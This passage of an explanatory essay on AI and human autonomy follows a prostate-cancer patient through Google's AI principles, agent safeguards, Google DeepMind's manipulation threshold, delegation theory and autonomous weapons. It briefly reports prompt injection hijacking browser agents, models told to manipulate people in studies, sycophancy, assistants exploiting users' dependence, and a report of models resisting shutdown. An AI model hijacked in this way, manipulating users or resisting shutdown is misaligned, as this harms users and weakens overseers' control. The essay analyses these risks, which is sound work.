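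Google also wanted people to take part in some decisions however well machines perform. It suggested that governments draw red lines, and that people should always be "meaningfully involved" in legal judgments of criminality and in certain life-altering decisions about medical treatment. It added that courts should never delegate the final decision on guilt or punishment to an AI system, even if the system could reduce bias. Google's reason was dignity, since people may fairly feel affronted if a machine alone decides, or appears to decide, about their credit, housing, treatment or guilt. But Google also thought that making every such decision by hand would be too slow to serve people in time.

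In a criminal trial, the rule about red lines is easy to reconcile with the rule about delegation, because the defendant never chose to hand his verdict to a machine. It is less clear how the rules apply to a patient who understands both options and asks the assistant to pick one. He has chosen to delegate, but the decision is plausibly one of the life-altering ones. Google did not specify which medical decisions it meant, or whether the person involved has to be the patient or could be his surgeon.

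Google called it a fallacy "in many instances" to expect a human in the loop to catch the machine's mistakes, though organisations often add human review for this reason. Reviewers can rarely check every output, so they usually see only the cases in which the system has low confidence. Suppose software reads 10,000 scans and passes the 500 with the lowest confidence to a radiologist. If it misreads a tumour with high confidence in one of the other 9,500, no human sees the mistake.

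Reviewers also tend to stop questioning a system that is rarely wrong. Reporting a problem takes time, and a false alarm may harm their reputation somewhat. Google suggested hiding the system's answer until reviewers have reached their own, requiring them to question a set number of outputs, or paying them for the errors they find.

This argument is a reason not to rely on a human reviewer as proof that a system is safe. A defendant may still have a claim to a human verdict on grounds of dignity, even if the judge rarely catches the machine's errors. Google accepted that society will probably always want humans to make some final decisions, regardless of accuracy or cost.

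### Levels of awareness, input and control

In the white paper, Google also rated the awareness, input and control of the person who operates an AI system, each on a scale from 0 to 3. Google's example of the highest level of control is a shop that tells its system never to refuse a loyal customer's return of a cheap purchase. The table below applies the same scale to the prostate patient.

| Level | Awareness | Input | Control |
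|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | He knows that the assistant exists and what it is for, and sees its recommendation | He can add nothing to what his records already supply | None |
| 1 | He knows roughly how it works and what commonly causes mistakes, such as outdated studies | He can adjust the initial information, for instance by adding that he dreads incontinence, and has guidance on when to do so | He can choose beforehand whether to use it |
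| 2 | He understands it in detail and has the training and tools to spot problems | He also learns which factors matter most, for example that a slightly lower test result would have changed the recommendation to monitoring | He can also reject its recommendation |
| 3 | He can also investigate why it recommended surgery in his particular case | He can also change how much weight it gives to survival and to continence | He can also set limits, such as never booking an irreversible procedure |

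The three ratings need not match. A patient who can refuse surgery has level 2 control, meaning he has the final decision, but if his awareness is at level 0, he has little basis for deciding.

Level 3 input may matter more to his autonomy than any level of control, because the weights represent how much quality of life he would give up for a better chance of survival. Today's assistants rarely have a setting for this. He can tell the assistant what he cares about, but he cannot easily check how much this changed the answer.

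Google's scale also describes an "operator", who in a hospital may well be a staff member. That person could be at level 3 on every measure while the patient is at level 0.

### The revised principles of 2025

In February 2025, Google replaced the seven principles with three, called bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google's *AI Principles* now commit the company to "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback mechanisms, which are meant to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted norms of international law and human rights. The new text keeps feedback but no longer mentions explanations, appeal, or human direction and control. Google also removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

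Google announced the change in *Responsible AI* and gave several reasons for it. AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had published common principles, and there was a global competition for leadership in AI, which Google thought democracies should win. These are reasons to revise a document from 2018, but none of them shows why a person should no longer expect an explanation or an appeal. Google added that its product policies and terms of use still apply, but its example, a ban on illegal use, restricts users rather than protecting them.

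The new wording is better in that it mentions users' goals, which the 2018 principles did not. This resembles the EU expert group's demand that systems help people choose in accordance with their own goals. But the new wording also replaces direction, which means deciding what a system should do, with oversight, which may mean only that somebody at the company is watching. The loss of explanations and appeal also matters most to people who never chose to use Google's AI, such as applicants assessed by a bank that uses it.

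### Control over agents

Google's later promises are more concrete. Many of them concern agents, which are AI systems that act for people, for example by sending emails or buying things. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, set out three principles:

- every agent has clearly defined human controllers;
- developers limit its powers to suit its purpose and the user's tolerance for risk;
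- people can observe what it does and, where feasible, how it plans.

An agent should ask for explicit confirmation before a critical or irreversible action, such as deleting a lot of data or authorising a large payment. Users must also be able to inspect and revoke any authority they give it. These requirements put the 2019 condition on delegation in a form engineers can implement. In *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, however, Google describes the paper as an "aspirational framework", so it does not guarantee that every Google product works this way.

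By February 2026, Google had put several of these ideas into practice. Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, described 2025 as the year AI became a "helpful, proactive partner". The report itself, Google's *Progress Report* (2026), covers an agent in the Chrome browser that uses Google's Gemini models to carry out tasks across several websites. A person must confirm sensitive actions, including payments, purchases, social media posts, and the use of passwords or other credentials.

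A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews the agent's proposed actions and vetoes those that do not fit the user's specific intent. Google also restricts the agent to data related to the task and checks web pages for prompt injection, which is the use of hidden instructions to hijack the agent. The threat is serious because a hijacked agent acts with the user's authority.

The progress report also covers Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's personal data. Users decide whether to connect each new source of data. They can also have conversations without personalisation and set their activity to be deleted automatically. For the patient, either choice has drawbacks. An assistant that has read his emails may be able to take his dread of hospitals into account, but it could also use that dread to pressure him.

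All these safeguards take the user's intent as given. If a lopsided summary has persuaded the patient to have surgery, booking the operation fits his intent and gives the second model no reason to veto it. The agent might ask him to confirm the use of his hospital password, but that would confirm only the login. The actions Google names do not include booking a free appointment, which could affect his life more than any purchase. The list is not exhaustive, so Chrome may ask in other cases too.

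One item in the progress report does concern the quality of the conversation. Google reports that Gemini 3 is less sycophantic, meaning less prone to tell users what they want to hear. A patient who leans towards surgery because he is frightened needs an assistant that will question that preference, and a sycophantic one would strengthen it.

### The threshold for harmful manipulation

Google's most direct policy on influence is in the Frontier Safety Framework, which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, first published in May 2024 to address severe risks from its most advanced models. In the third version, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk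 of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The next version, 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026 in the version history in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. If an alert indicates that a model may be getting close to the threshold, staff assess the risk and plan a response. The company can still release a model that has reached the threshold if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

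If other public models are already equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, the others could use the weakest safeguards in the industry as an excuse.

The manipulation threshold in Google's Frontier Safety Framework leaves out most of what could happen to the patient. The framework classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that somebody uses the model to cause harm, and the harm must be on a large scale. An assistant that nudges one man towards surgery falls well short of this, and one that nudges a million men may also fall short if nobody set out to misuse it. For some other risks, such as biological weapons, the April 2026 version adds a lower level to track significant but less severe dangers. Manipulation has no such level. Google describes the manipulation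 threshold as a "research" level, and the framework addresses only severe and significant risks, leaving others to the company's wider safety practices.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, explains how Google DeepMind distinguishes harmful manipulation from acceptable persuasion. Harmful manipulation exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices, while rational persuasion uses facts and evidence to help them make choices in their own interest. The laboratory ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told the model to be manipulative in some conditions but not in others, then measured how often it used manipulative tactics and whether it changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

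The models used such tactics most when told to. Success in one domain did not predict success in another. The models were least effective on health, where the researchers looked at preferences for dietary supplements. Choosing a supplement is very different from deciding on cancer surgery, so the finding on health should not reassure the patient much. King also warns that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

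Neither King's definition nor the ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act clearly covers manipulation that leads someone to a good choice. The threshold builds on 2024 research by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, who had criticised efforts to limit harm from AI persuasion for paying more attention to its outcome than to the process. The process matters more for autonomy, because a person can lose control of a decision that goes well.

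### Research on assistants, and what other developers promise

Some researchers at Google DeepMind have taken a much broader view of users' autonomy than the company's policies do. In April 2024, Iason Gabriel and many colleagues from the laboratory and several universities published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a research paper that does not bind Google. They argued that developers must balance the claims of the user, the developer, society and the assistant itself, and that an assistant is misaligned if it favours one of these too much at another's expense. For example, it might serve the developer's commercial interests by keeping a user talking for longer than is good for them.

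Gabriel and colleagues also discussed relationships that build up over months or years. An assistant might limit a person's opportunities to develop, exploit their emotional dependence, or let them come to rely on it in practical matters when the company has made no adequate commitment to their needs. A patient who has managed his monitoring through an assistant for ten years would face this last problem if the company discontinued it, even if the assistant had always asked him to confirm each blood test.

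Anthropic and OpenAI have written more than Google about independent thinking in the documents that set out how Claude and ChatGPT should behave. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* resembles Google's approach and lists keeping humans in control first among its five principles for agents. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude goes further. It rules out influence that bypasses a person's rational agency, and asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over dependence. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who only wants working code does not have to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills should get a different kind of help.

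The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the company's models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users. The models should present contested questions fairly and help users reach their own conclusions.

Anthropic's condition is close to Christman's test of whether a person would, on reflection, feel alienated from a desire. It suits the patient's problem better than a confirmation button does, because it applies to the framing and the advice as well as the final action. But it is much harder to check whether an assistant left a patient's judgment intact than whether a browser asks before it pays for something. Writing a rule into a constitution also does not ensure that the model follows it.

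### Google and the EU compared

| | Google | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Mainly users, although the 2019 white paper also considers people whom others judge with AI | Users and people affected by decisions |
| What is promised | Confirmation of sensitive actions, authority that users can revoke, a choice about personal data, tests for severe manipulation | In the guidelines, meaningful choice and no unjustified influence; in law, oversight of high-risk systems, some explanations and appeals, and a ban on some harmful manipulation |
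| Who can enforce it | Mainly Google | Nobody for the guidelines; authorities and courts for the law |

For someone who uses an agent himself, Google's safeguards are in one way stronger than the AI Act. Chrome prompts the user to confirm a payment, whereas Article 14 of the Act covers oversight by staff at an organisation that deploys a high-risk system. Google's safeguards are also already in place, while Article 14 does not apply yet. The reverse is true for a loan applicant. If a bank uses a Google model to assess him, the bank is the user, and prompting it to confirm a refusal does not help him, whereas EU law may give him an explanation or a human review.

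Google can change its promises, as it did in 2025 when it removed the commitments to explanations and appeal from its principles. Google reports that a forum within Google DeepMind approves the release of models. A council of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on the most advanced AI. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, test some models in advance, but Google decides whether to release them. Customers have some recourse, since a company that advertises a safeguard it does not provide may break consumer law.

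Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) recommends stronger outside control of frontier AI in the United States, through a regulator that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and independent auditors would check each year whether they had. The auditors' reports would go to the regulator confidentially, so the public could not use them to challenge a company.

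The regulator's first benchmarks would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not manipulation. An audit could presumably still cover a developer's own manipulation threshold. For everyday applications such as chatbots, Google opposes new regulatory regimes that duplicate or conflict with existing law. It supports "meaningful human oversight in critical employment decisions" and rules to stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence in children. Neither measure would help a 64-year-old man whose assistant gave him accurate but one-sided advice about surgery.

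## The case that people stay free if they hold the final decision

Most frameworks for AI protect autonomy by giving a person authority over the AI system. On this view, people become unfree when someone or something else can decide without them, not merely when they are influenced. A human surgeon would influence the prostate patient too. As long as the patient can refuse the AI system's answers and take back any task he has handed over, the system has only the power he lends it.

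This view is practical for courts, which can establish who was able to cancel an operation but would struggle to tell whether the patient's wish for surgery was really his own. It also guards against paternalism. If a hospital could override a patient's decision on the grounds that an AI system had influenced him too much, the hospital would itself be taking the decision away from him.

### The power to decide whether to decide

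In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) gave the view its best-known form. They compared six existing sets of AI principles with the principles of medical ethics, which include autonomy. They noted that patients mostly lose autonomy involuntarily, because they lack the mental capacity to decide, whereas people who adopt AI give up some of their decision-making power willingly. Respect for autonomy therefore has to involve a balance between the decisions people make themselves and those they delegate.

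Floridi and colleagues called their solution "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model. People should always keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. They may cede a decision when they have an overriding reason, such as the machine's greater efficacy, but they must be able to take it back. For example, a pilot can turn off the autopilot and regain full control of the plane, so the pilot remains in command even while the autopilot is flying.

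If this is right, delegating a task can be a way to exercise autonomy rather than lose it, which fits Prunkl's example of Sarah, who had a friend do her shopping. The number of tasks someone delegates would then be a poor measure of their freedom, because a person who delegates twenty tasks and can take back any of them would be freer than one who gives up a single task permanently.

The argument needs several conditions, most of which Floridi and colleagues mention in different places. A delegation respects everyone's autonomy if:

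- the person chose to delegate and knew enough about how the system would act in their place;
- they had a real alternative;
- they can override individual results;
- they can revoke the whole arrangement;
- anyone else whom the results affect can appeal to somebody with the authority to change them.

### Testing the conditions on the patient

Suppose the patient chooses monitoring and lets the assistant run it, and the assistant also books an operation if a marker in his blood passes a threshold.

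To make an informed choice, the patient needs to know where the threshold is, how often it leads to needless operations, and whether the assistant considers continence or only the risk from the cancer. The hospital could put all this on one page, and he would not need to know how the model works. A patient who delegates because he cannot judge the medicine has a harder choice, since he cannot foresee what the assistant would do and can only look at its record. That seems good enough, because people choose surgeons in the same way, but he should get the record from someone other than the assistant. If the assistant also suggested that he delegate, his decision to delegate is open to the same doubts as the decision it replaced.

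If a patient would otherwise have to wait four months for a urologist, his agreement to use the assistant does not mean much. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that people in a society are not equally able to decide, and a patient with a urologist in the family can refuse the assistant far more easily than one without. The hospital would have to pay for enough staff to give every patient a real alternative, but it has a financial reason not to, since the assistant saves more money when fewer patients insist on seeing a human.

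*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the power to override from the power to revoke, which are easy to confuse. It distinguishes the authority to carry out a task, to split it into smaller ones, to start new ones, and to change the collaboration itself. When the patient cancels a blood test, he overrides one decision, and the assistant orders another test next month. To revoke the arrangement, he needs authority over the collaboration, so that he can dismiss the assistant and hand the monitoring to a nurse. If the hospital no longer has a nurse who can do it, he can override the assistant as often as he likes but has no practical way to revoke the delegation.

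Neither the power to override nor the power to revoke helps a patient once surgery starts. Suppose software guides the operation and determines from live images whether the surgeon can spare the nerves that control erections. The patient cannot override the software while he is unconscious, and revoking anything afterwards will not restore the nerves. Read literally, the requirement that he be able to revoke would rule out this use of software, as would Google's similar condition.

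That reading is too strict. Patients already give human surgeons this kind of discretion, and few people think it makes them unfree. An irreversible choice can be free, but the other conditions then matter more. If the patient has misunderstood how the assistant sends reminders, he can switch them off once he finds out, so a rough understanding is enough. He can't undo an operation, so he needs to understand the trade-off beforehand.

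A more sensible rule is that he must be able to revoke the delegation until the last moment when the decision can be reversed, and that the delegation lapses unless he confirms it then. He can also set limits on what follows, such as sparing the nerves unless the cancer has reached them. While he is unconscious, the surgeon can override the software on his behalf. An assistant that books an operation by default and counts his silence as agreement would break this rule.

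The patient may also want some protection from himself. If he knows he panics after every bad reading, he might ask the assistant to wait two weeks before it books anything. Floridi and colleagues approve of such "self-nudging", which they compare to setting an alarm clock. A two-week delay meets the condition because it leaves the decision with him, but an assistant that permanently refused him surgery would not. The condition may be slightly too strict, since people sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves for longer.

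The patient's delegation mostly affects the patient, but the hospital has also delegated the ranking of patients for operating slots. A man whose operation the software postpones by six weeks never agreed to that. Of the five conditions, only appeal helps him. Olenski (2026), in *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, argues that patients need to know when AI influences a consequential decision, and to be able to correct important context and reach a person with the authority to reconsider. Floridi and colleagues suggested an ombudsperson for AI and a guided complaints process.

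It matters what the person with authority actually does. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI system would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would make the final decision, but agreeing would take only a signature, while disagreeing would mean revising the recommendation and having the agency investigate the discrepancy. Overseers often defer to AI even without such a disincentive to disagree.

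### Decisions that nobody may delegate

On a stricter version of the view, people must keep some decisions even if delegating them would meet every condition. Floridi and colleagues allowed for this when they recommended consulting the public about which decisions people should not delegate to AI. In one of the documents they compared, a committee of the British House of Lords had already ruled out giving AI an autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

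UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, took a similar position in its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. It wanted a human to have the final say wherever a decision is hard to reverse, which would include prostate surgery. People may cede control to AI in limited contexts, but as a rule they should not cede life-and-death decisions. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, it must also always be possible to hold humans liable.

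The words "as a rule" matter because they allow exceptions. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds. If a person had to approve the shock first, the patient could die waiting. UNESCO's rule makes more sense for decisions that leave time to think and require people to weigh competing values.

The World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, also from 2021, lists protecting autonomy as its first principle. It requires that humans remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions, that clinicians can override AI systems, and that patients give valid informed consent. These requirements are usually compatible, but they can conflict. If the patient has good reason to trust the assistant's advice and his surgeon overrules it, a human controls the medical decision, but that human is the surgeon rather than the patient.

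*The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of such a right, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among the many governments that have endorsed one. The proposals would generally make important decisions by algorithms subject to review by a human with final authority. Wisconsin's supreme court held in 2016 that an algorithm's risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

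The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that humans already choose the data and goals for nearly every algorithm that classifies people. A right that required only some human involvement would therefore be satisfied almost automatically. Huq concludes that the right has to mean human judgment after the machine has classified the person.

### Weizenbaum's argument

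Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a radical argument for reserving decisions to humans. In the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing users' sentences as questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he granted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions and might get some right. But he thought nobody should give them such tasks, because they would decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", as quoted in *The Limits of Computation*.

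Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes Weizenbaum as saying that only humans ought to attempt some acts of thought, "however intelligent machines may be made to be". His argument therefore does not depend on what machines are unable to do. As Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains, he regarded deciding as a computation that someone can eventually program, but thought choosing requires judgment, which draws on emotions and other things that are not mathematical.

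Weizenbaum recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum replied that people know some things only because they have a human body and because other people have treated them as human beings.

Today's language models make this reply harder to assess. They have learned from an enormous record of human life and can describe shame or grief better than many judges could. Weizenbaum could still say that describing shame is different from experiencing it, but he would then have to show that the experience matters to the decision even when a machine without it would reach the same verdict. This is plausible for a criminal sentence, which is partly one community member's condemnation of another, but much less so for reading a scan, where the patient mainly wants the tumour found.

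### Dignity

Criminal sentencing is a good example of the argument from dignity, because people may have a claim to face someone who understands what the sentence will mean for them. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about humans involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that people who want to replace flawed human decision-makers with machines do not account for these.

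Huq doubts that human decisions respect people more than machine decisions do. A welfare claimant may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger who ranks them in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes them. An impersonal system may be less humiliating. Huq mentions users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. The prostate patient might also find it easier to tell a machine than a surgeon how much he fears impotence.

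This is a strong objection to forcing a human decision on everyone, but not to offering one. If some people feel degraded by a machine's verdict and others by a stranger's, respecting their dignity seems to mean letting them choose. American criminal courts offer some precedent, since a defendant can often give up the right to a jury and have a judge decide instead.

Huq suspects that the demand for a human decision-maker may be little more than an "aesthetic preference", and that our children may find machine decisions normal. *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review's commentary on his article, predicts that people may one day call for governments to decide by AI. If they do, requiring a human decision to protect their dignity would go against what they asked for.

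### Responsibility and autonomous weapons

Weizenbaum also worried about responsibility. He wrote in 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it. UNESCO's liability rule responds to the same worry.

But a legal system can hold people responsible without having them make each decision. A hospital can be liable for its scheduling software, as it is for a faulty scanner. Floridi and colleagues propose clearly assigning accountability to people or organisations and requiring liability insurance for some kinds of AI. Having a person decide in name only can even make responsibility less clear. If one of Nevada's referees signs a bad recommendation after reviewing it for five minutes, the agency could blame her for the error of a system she did not choose.

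But people want more from responsibility than liability provides. A hospital's insurer can compensate a patient, but it cannot explain why the patient's operation was less urgent than someone else's, or regret having thought so. When a decision does someone grave and deliberate harm, it seems reasonable to insist that a particular person made that decision and can answer for it.

The idea that people should hold the final decision is a large part of the case against autonomous weapons, which the UN defines as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, August 2026) reported a warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) holds that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

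States have not agreed to make this a binding rule. A UN conference on conventional weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference works by consensus, and opponents of the mandate included the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A group of governmental experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

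The conditions for free delegation do not explain what is wrong with these weapons. A commander's delegation would be entirely free if he knew exactly how a drone selects targets, had other weapons available, and could stop the attack or withdraw the drone. But the person the drone targets has not agreed to any of this, and cannot appeal after being killed. The objection therefore has to rest on what the commander owes that person, and delegating freely is not enough to fulfill that duty.

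Defenders of the weapons answer that a machine does not panic or take revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Huq replies that full automation makes each strike cheaper, so armies may carry out more of them. Even a weapon that makes fewer mistakes per strike could kill more innocent people if armies use it far more often. If keeping humans involved reduced the number of strikes without seriously harming the war effort, there could be an obligation to keep them involved.

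### Mercy and bias

A human judge can also spare someone who would be punished under the rules. Weizenbaum listed compassion among the qualities he thought computers would always lack, and it is not obvious why a program that applies its criteria consistently would make an exception.

Huq replies that mercy is by definition something nobody has a right to, so it is a poor basis for a right to a human decision. That conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who buys a lottery ticket has no right to win, but does have a right to have the ticket included in the draw. Similarly, a defendant could have no right to mercy and still have a right to a judge who is capable of it.

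A bigger problem is that the discretion judges need to show mercy also lets them favour some defendants, which gives the others little reason to welcome it. In 2005, the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Huq treats the guidelines as a very simple algorithm, and the ruling as an experiment in adding human judgment to it. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some jurisdictions. Part of this variation may reflect attention to circumstances that the guidelines ignored, but some studies found that racial disparities increased too.

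### Contesting a decision

Besides guilty people who seek mercy, others need someone to listen because the machine has the facts about them wrong. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the error until one conscientious person looked into it, and more computing power would not have helped Taylor if nobody had corrected the record.

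Her case is a good argument for reconsidering decisions, but a weaker one for having a human make every decision. Huq warns that a reviewer who corrects some errors may add others. In several studies, probation officers who overrode a statistical prediction of reoffending made the predictions less accurate overall. If only people who receive a bad result can demand a review, the new errors will also be unevenly distributed.

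Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision," which would let people insist that a system use sound training data and meet common industry standards. That would help people harmed by a badly designed system, but it would not have been enough for Taylor, because a well-designed system can still receive a false record. She needed a way to submit new facts to a reviewer who could act on them.

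An AI system could now do part of this job, because it can read a letter of complaint and compare it with the file. The best reason to keep a human involved is that a second copy of the same model may repeat the first one's mistake, whereas a person is likely to make different mistakes.

### When the human decides worse

The most serious objection to reserving decisions for humans is that their errors may harm people. Huq cites a study of domestic violence arraignments in which replacing judges' decisions with a machine's predictions could have cut reoffending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. After pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. People then made the decisions instead and found such pipes at a far lower rate.

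These examples have limits. Researchers dispute whether anyone can reliably predict if a particular person will be violent, and the share of defendants who reoffend does not show how many harmless people a system would keep in jail. Flint's residents may also have had reasons to distrust any official tool. But the objection requires only that machines do better in some cases. Suppose human officials wrongly refuse 80 out of 1,000 benefit claims and a machine wrongly refuses 50. Insisting on human decisions would then deny benefits to 30 more people who are entitled to them, which hardly seems to protect their autonomy.

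Someone who holds the strict view can accept that consequence for a small number of decisions, or can limit the view to decisions that involve more than prediction. Finding a pipe is a matter of fact, while deciding how severely to punish someone is partly a moral question, and no error rate can settle what counts as the right answer. Huq largely agrees about moral questions, but for a technical reason, since he thought in 2020 that machines could not make decisions with an ethical element "any time in the foreseeable future". Systems like Nevada's now analyse testimony and recommend rulings. Anyone who wants to keep machines out of such decisions can therefore no longer rely on technical limits, and will need one of the principled reasons that Huq rejected.

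### Where the two versions disagree

Both versions give humans authority over AI, but they differ on whether the person who holds that authority may give it up. On the permissive version, the authority exists for that person's benefit, so they can delegate as much as they like if the conditions hold. On the strict version, there are some decisions nobody should delegate, because they also involve duties to other people or are too central to a human life.

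The strict version is convincing for criminal verdicts and lethal force because the people making those decisions have duties to others. A judge holds the power to convict for the sake of the defendant and the public, so the judge's wish to delegate it counts for little. A competent adult's decision about his own body is different. If the prostate patient understands both treatments, has seen an independent record of the assistant's advice, and could talk to a surgeon instead, he may still prefer to let the assistant pick. Forbidding this would take an option away from him in the name of his autonomy.

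Weizenbaum would probably object that the patient is handing over a choice and not just a calculation. The objection is partly right, because no medical record shows how many months of life the patient would give up to stay continent. If he does not tell the assistant, it has to use somebody else's answer, such as an average from other patients or a value its developers set. He can let the assistant pick the treatment, but he first has to work out what he cares about, unless he is content with such a substitute.

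## The case that working with AI can make people freer

Before the prostate patient can sensibly hand over his choice, he has to work out how much he minds each outcome, and an AI assistant may help him do that. People who think AI can enlarge autonomy start from cases like this. They compare the patient using the assistant with the same man relying on a leaflet, a search engine and perhaps fifteen minutes with a urologist. It would be wrong to compare him with an ideal patient who understands everything and is free of all influence, because no such patient exists.

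Four arguments support this view. They rest on different claims, so one can fail without bringing down the others.

### Tools as part of a person's thinking

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argued that some thinking happens outside the head. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, but turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to see whether it fits. If a brain implant did the same work, most people would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason not to call it thinking when it happens on a screen.

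They then extended the claim to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because it does for him what memory does for Inga. They listed four features that make his case so clear:

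- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant;
- he can get the information without difficulty;
- he automatically endorses what he finds;
- he consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They considered the first three crucial and the fourth arguable.

On this argument, if an assistant is part of the patient's own thinking, reasoning with it takes away no more of his autonomy than remembering does, and depriving him of it would be the real injury. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark predicts that people will "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I."

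A commercial assistant can probably meet the conditions about access. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that power cuts or cyberattacks could make AI services unavailable. A company can also withdraw a model or raise its price. But Clark and Chalmers thought occasional interruptions matter little, since people also lose access to their memories when they sleep or get drunk.

The conditions about endorsement are harder to meet. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook without checking it because he wrote the entries. A generative assistant writes sentences the patient has never seen, and if he automatically endorses them, he is deferring to it. Without the fourth condition, the third nearly describes automation bias.

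The company can also change the system. Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe the new information if somebody tampered with his notebook. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. The patient would find it even harder to notice an update that made his assistant give survival slightly more weight relative to continence.

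A defender can reply that brains can be tampered with too. Clark and Chalmers noted that Inga has her belief even though a surgeon could interfere with her memory. But surgeons hardly ever do that, while AI companies routinely update their models. A better reply makes a narrower claim. Notes that the patient dictates about his fears and priorities could meet all four conditions if he can read them at any time and only he can edit them, but the assistant's recommendation would not.

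Clark's more recent work also suggests that a close connection to a resource is not enough to make it part of a cognitive system. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected a language model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and concluded that the two did not form an extended cognitive system. Their question was about extending a machine, but a patient who consults a useful source does not automatically make it part of his mind either.

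Even if the assistant becomes part of the patient's mind, its contributions might still not be his own in the sense that matters for autonomy. The craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict is entirely inside his head but still alien to him. The extended mind thesis may be more useful as a reason to restrict companies. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company that quietly changed an assistant the patient had come to rely on would owe him much more than a notice about new terms of service.

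### Attention for what matters

Danaher (2018), in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, examines a more modest argument. He takes it from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number and should be saved for decisive moments. In outline, it runs:

1. Mental effort is limited, so effort spent on trivial matters leaves less for important ones.
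2. It is good to have the time and ability to think about important matters.
3. AI assistants reduce the effort that people spend on trivial matters.
4. So it would be good to hand more mental work to them.

The patient has to request scans from another hospital, look up abbreviations and arrange time off. If the assistant does all that, he has more energy to think about whether he could live with incontinence.

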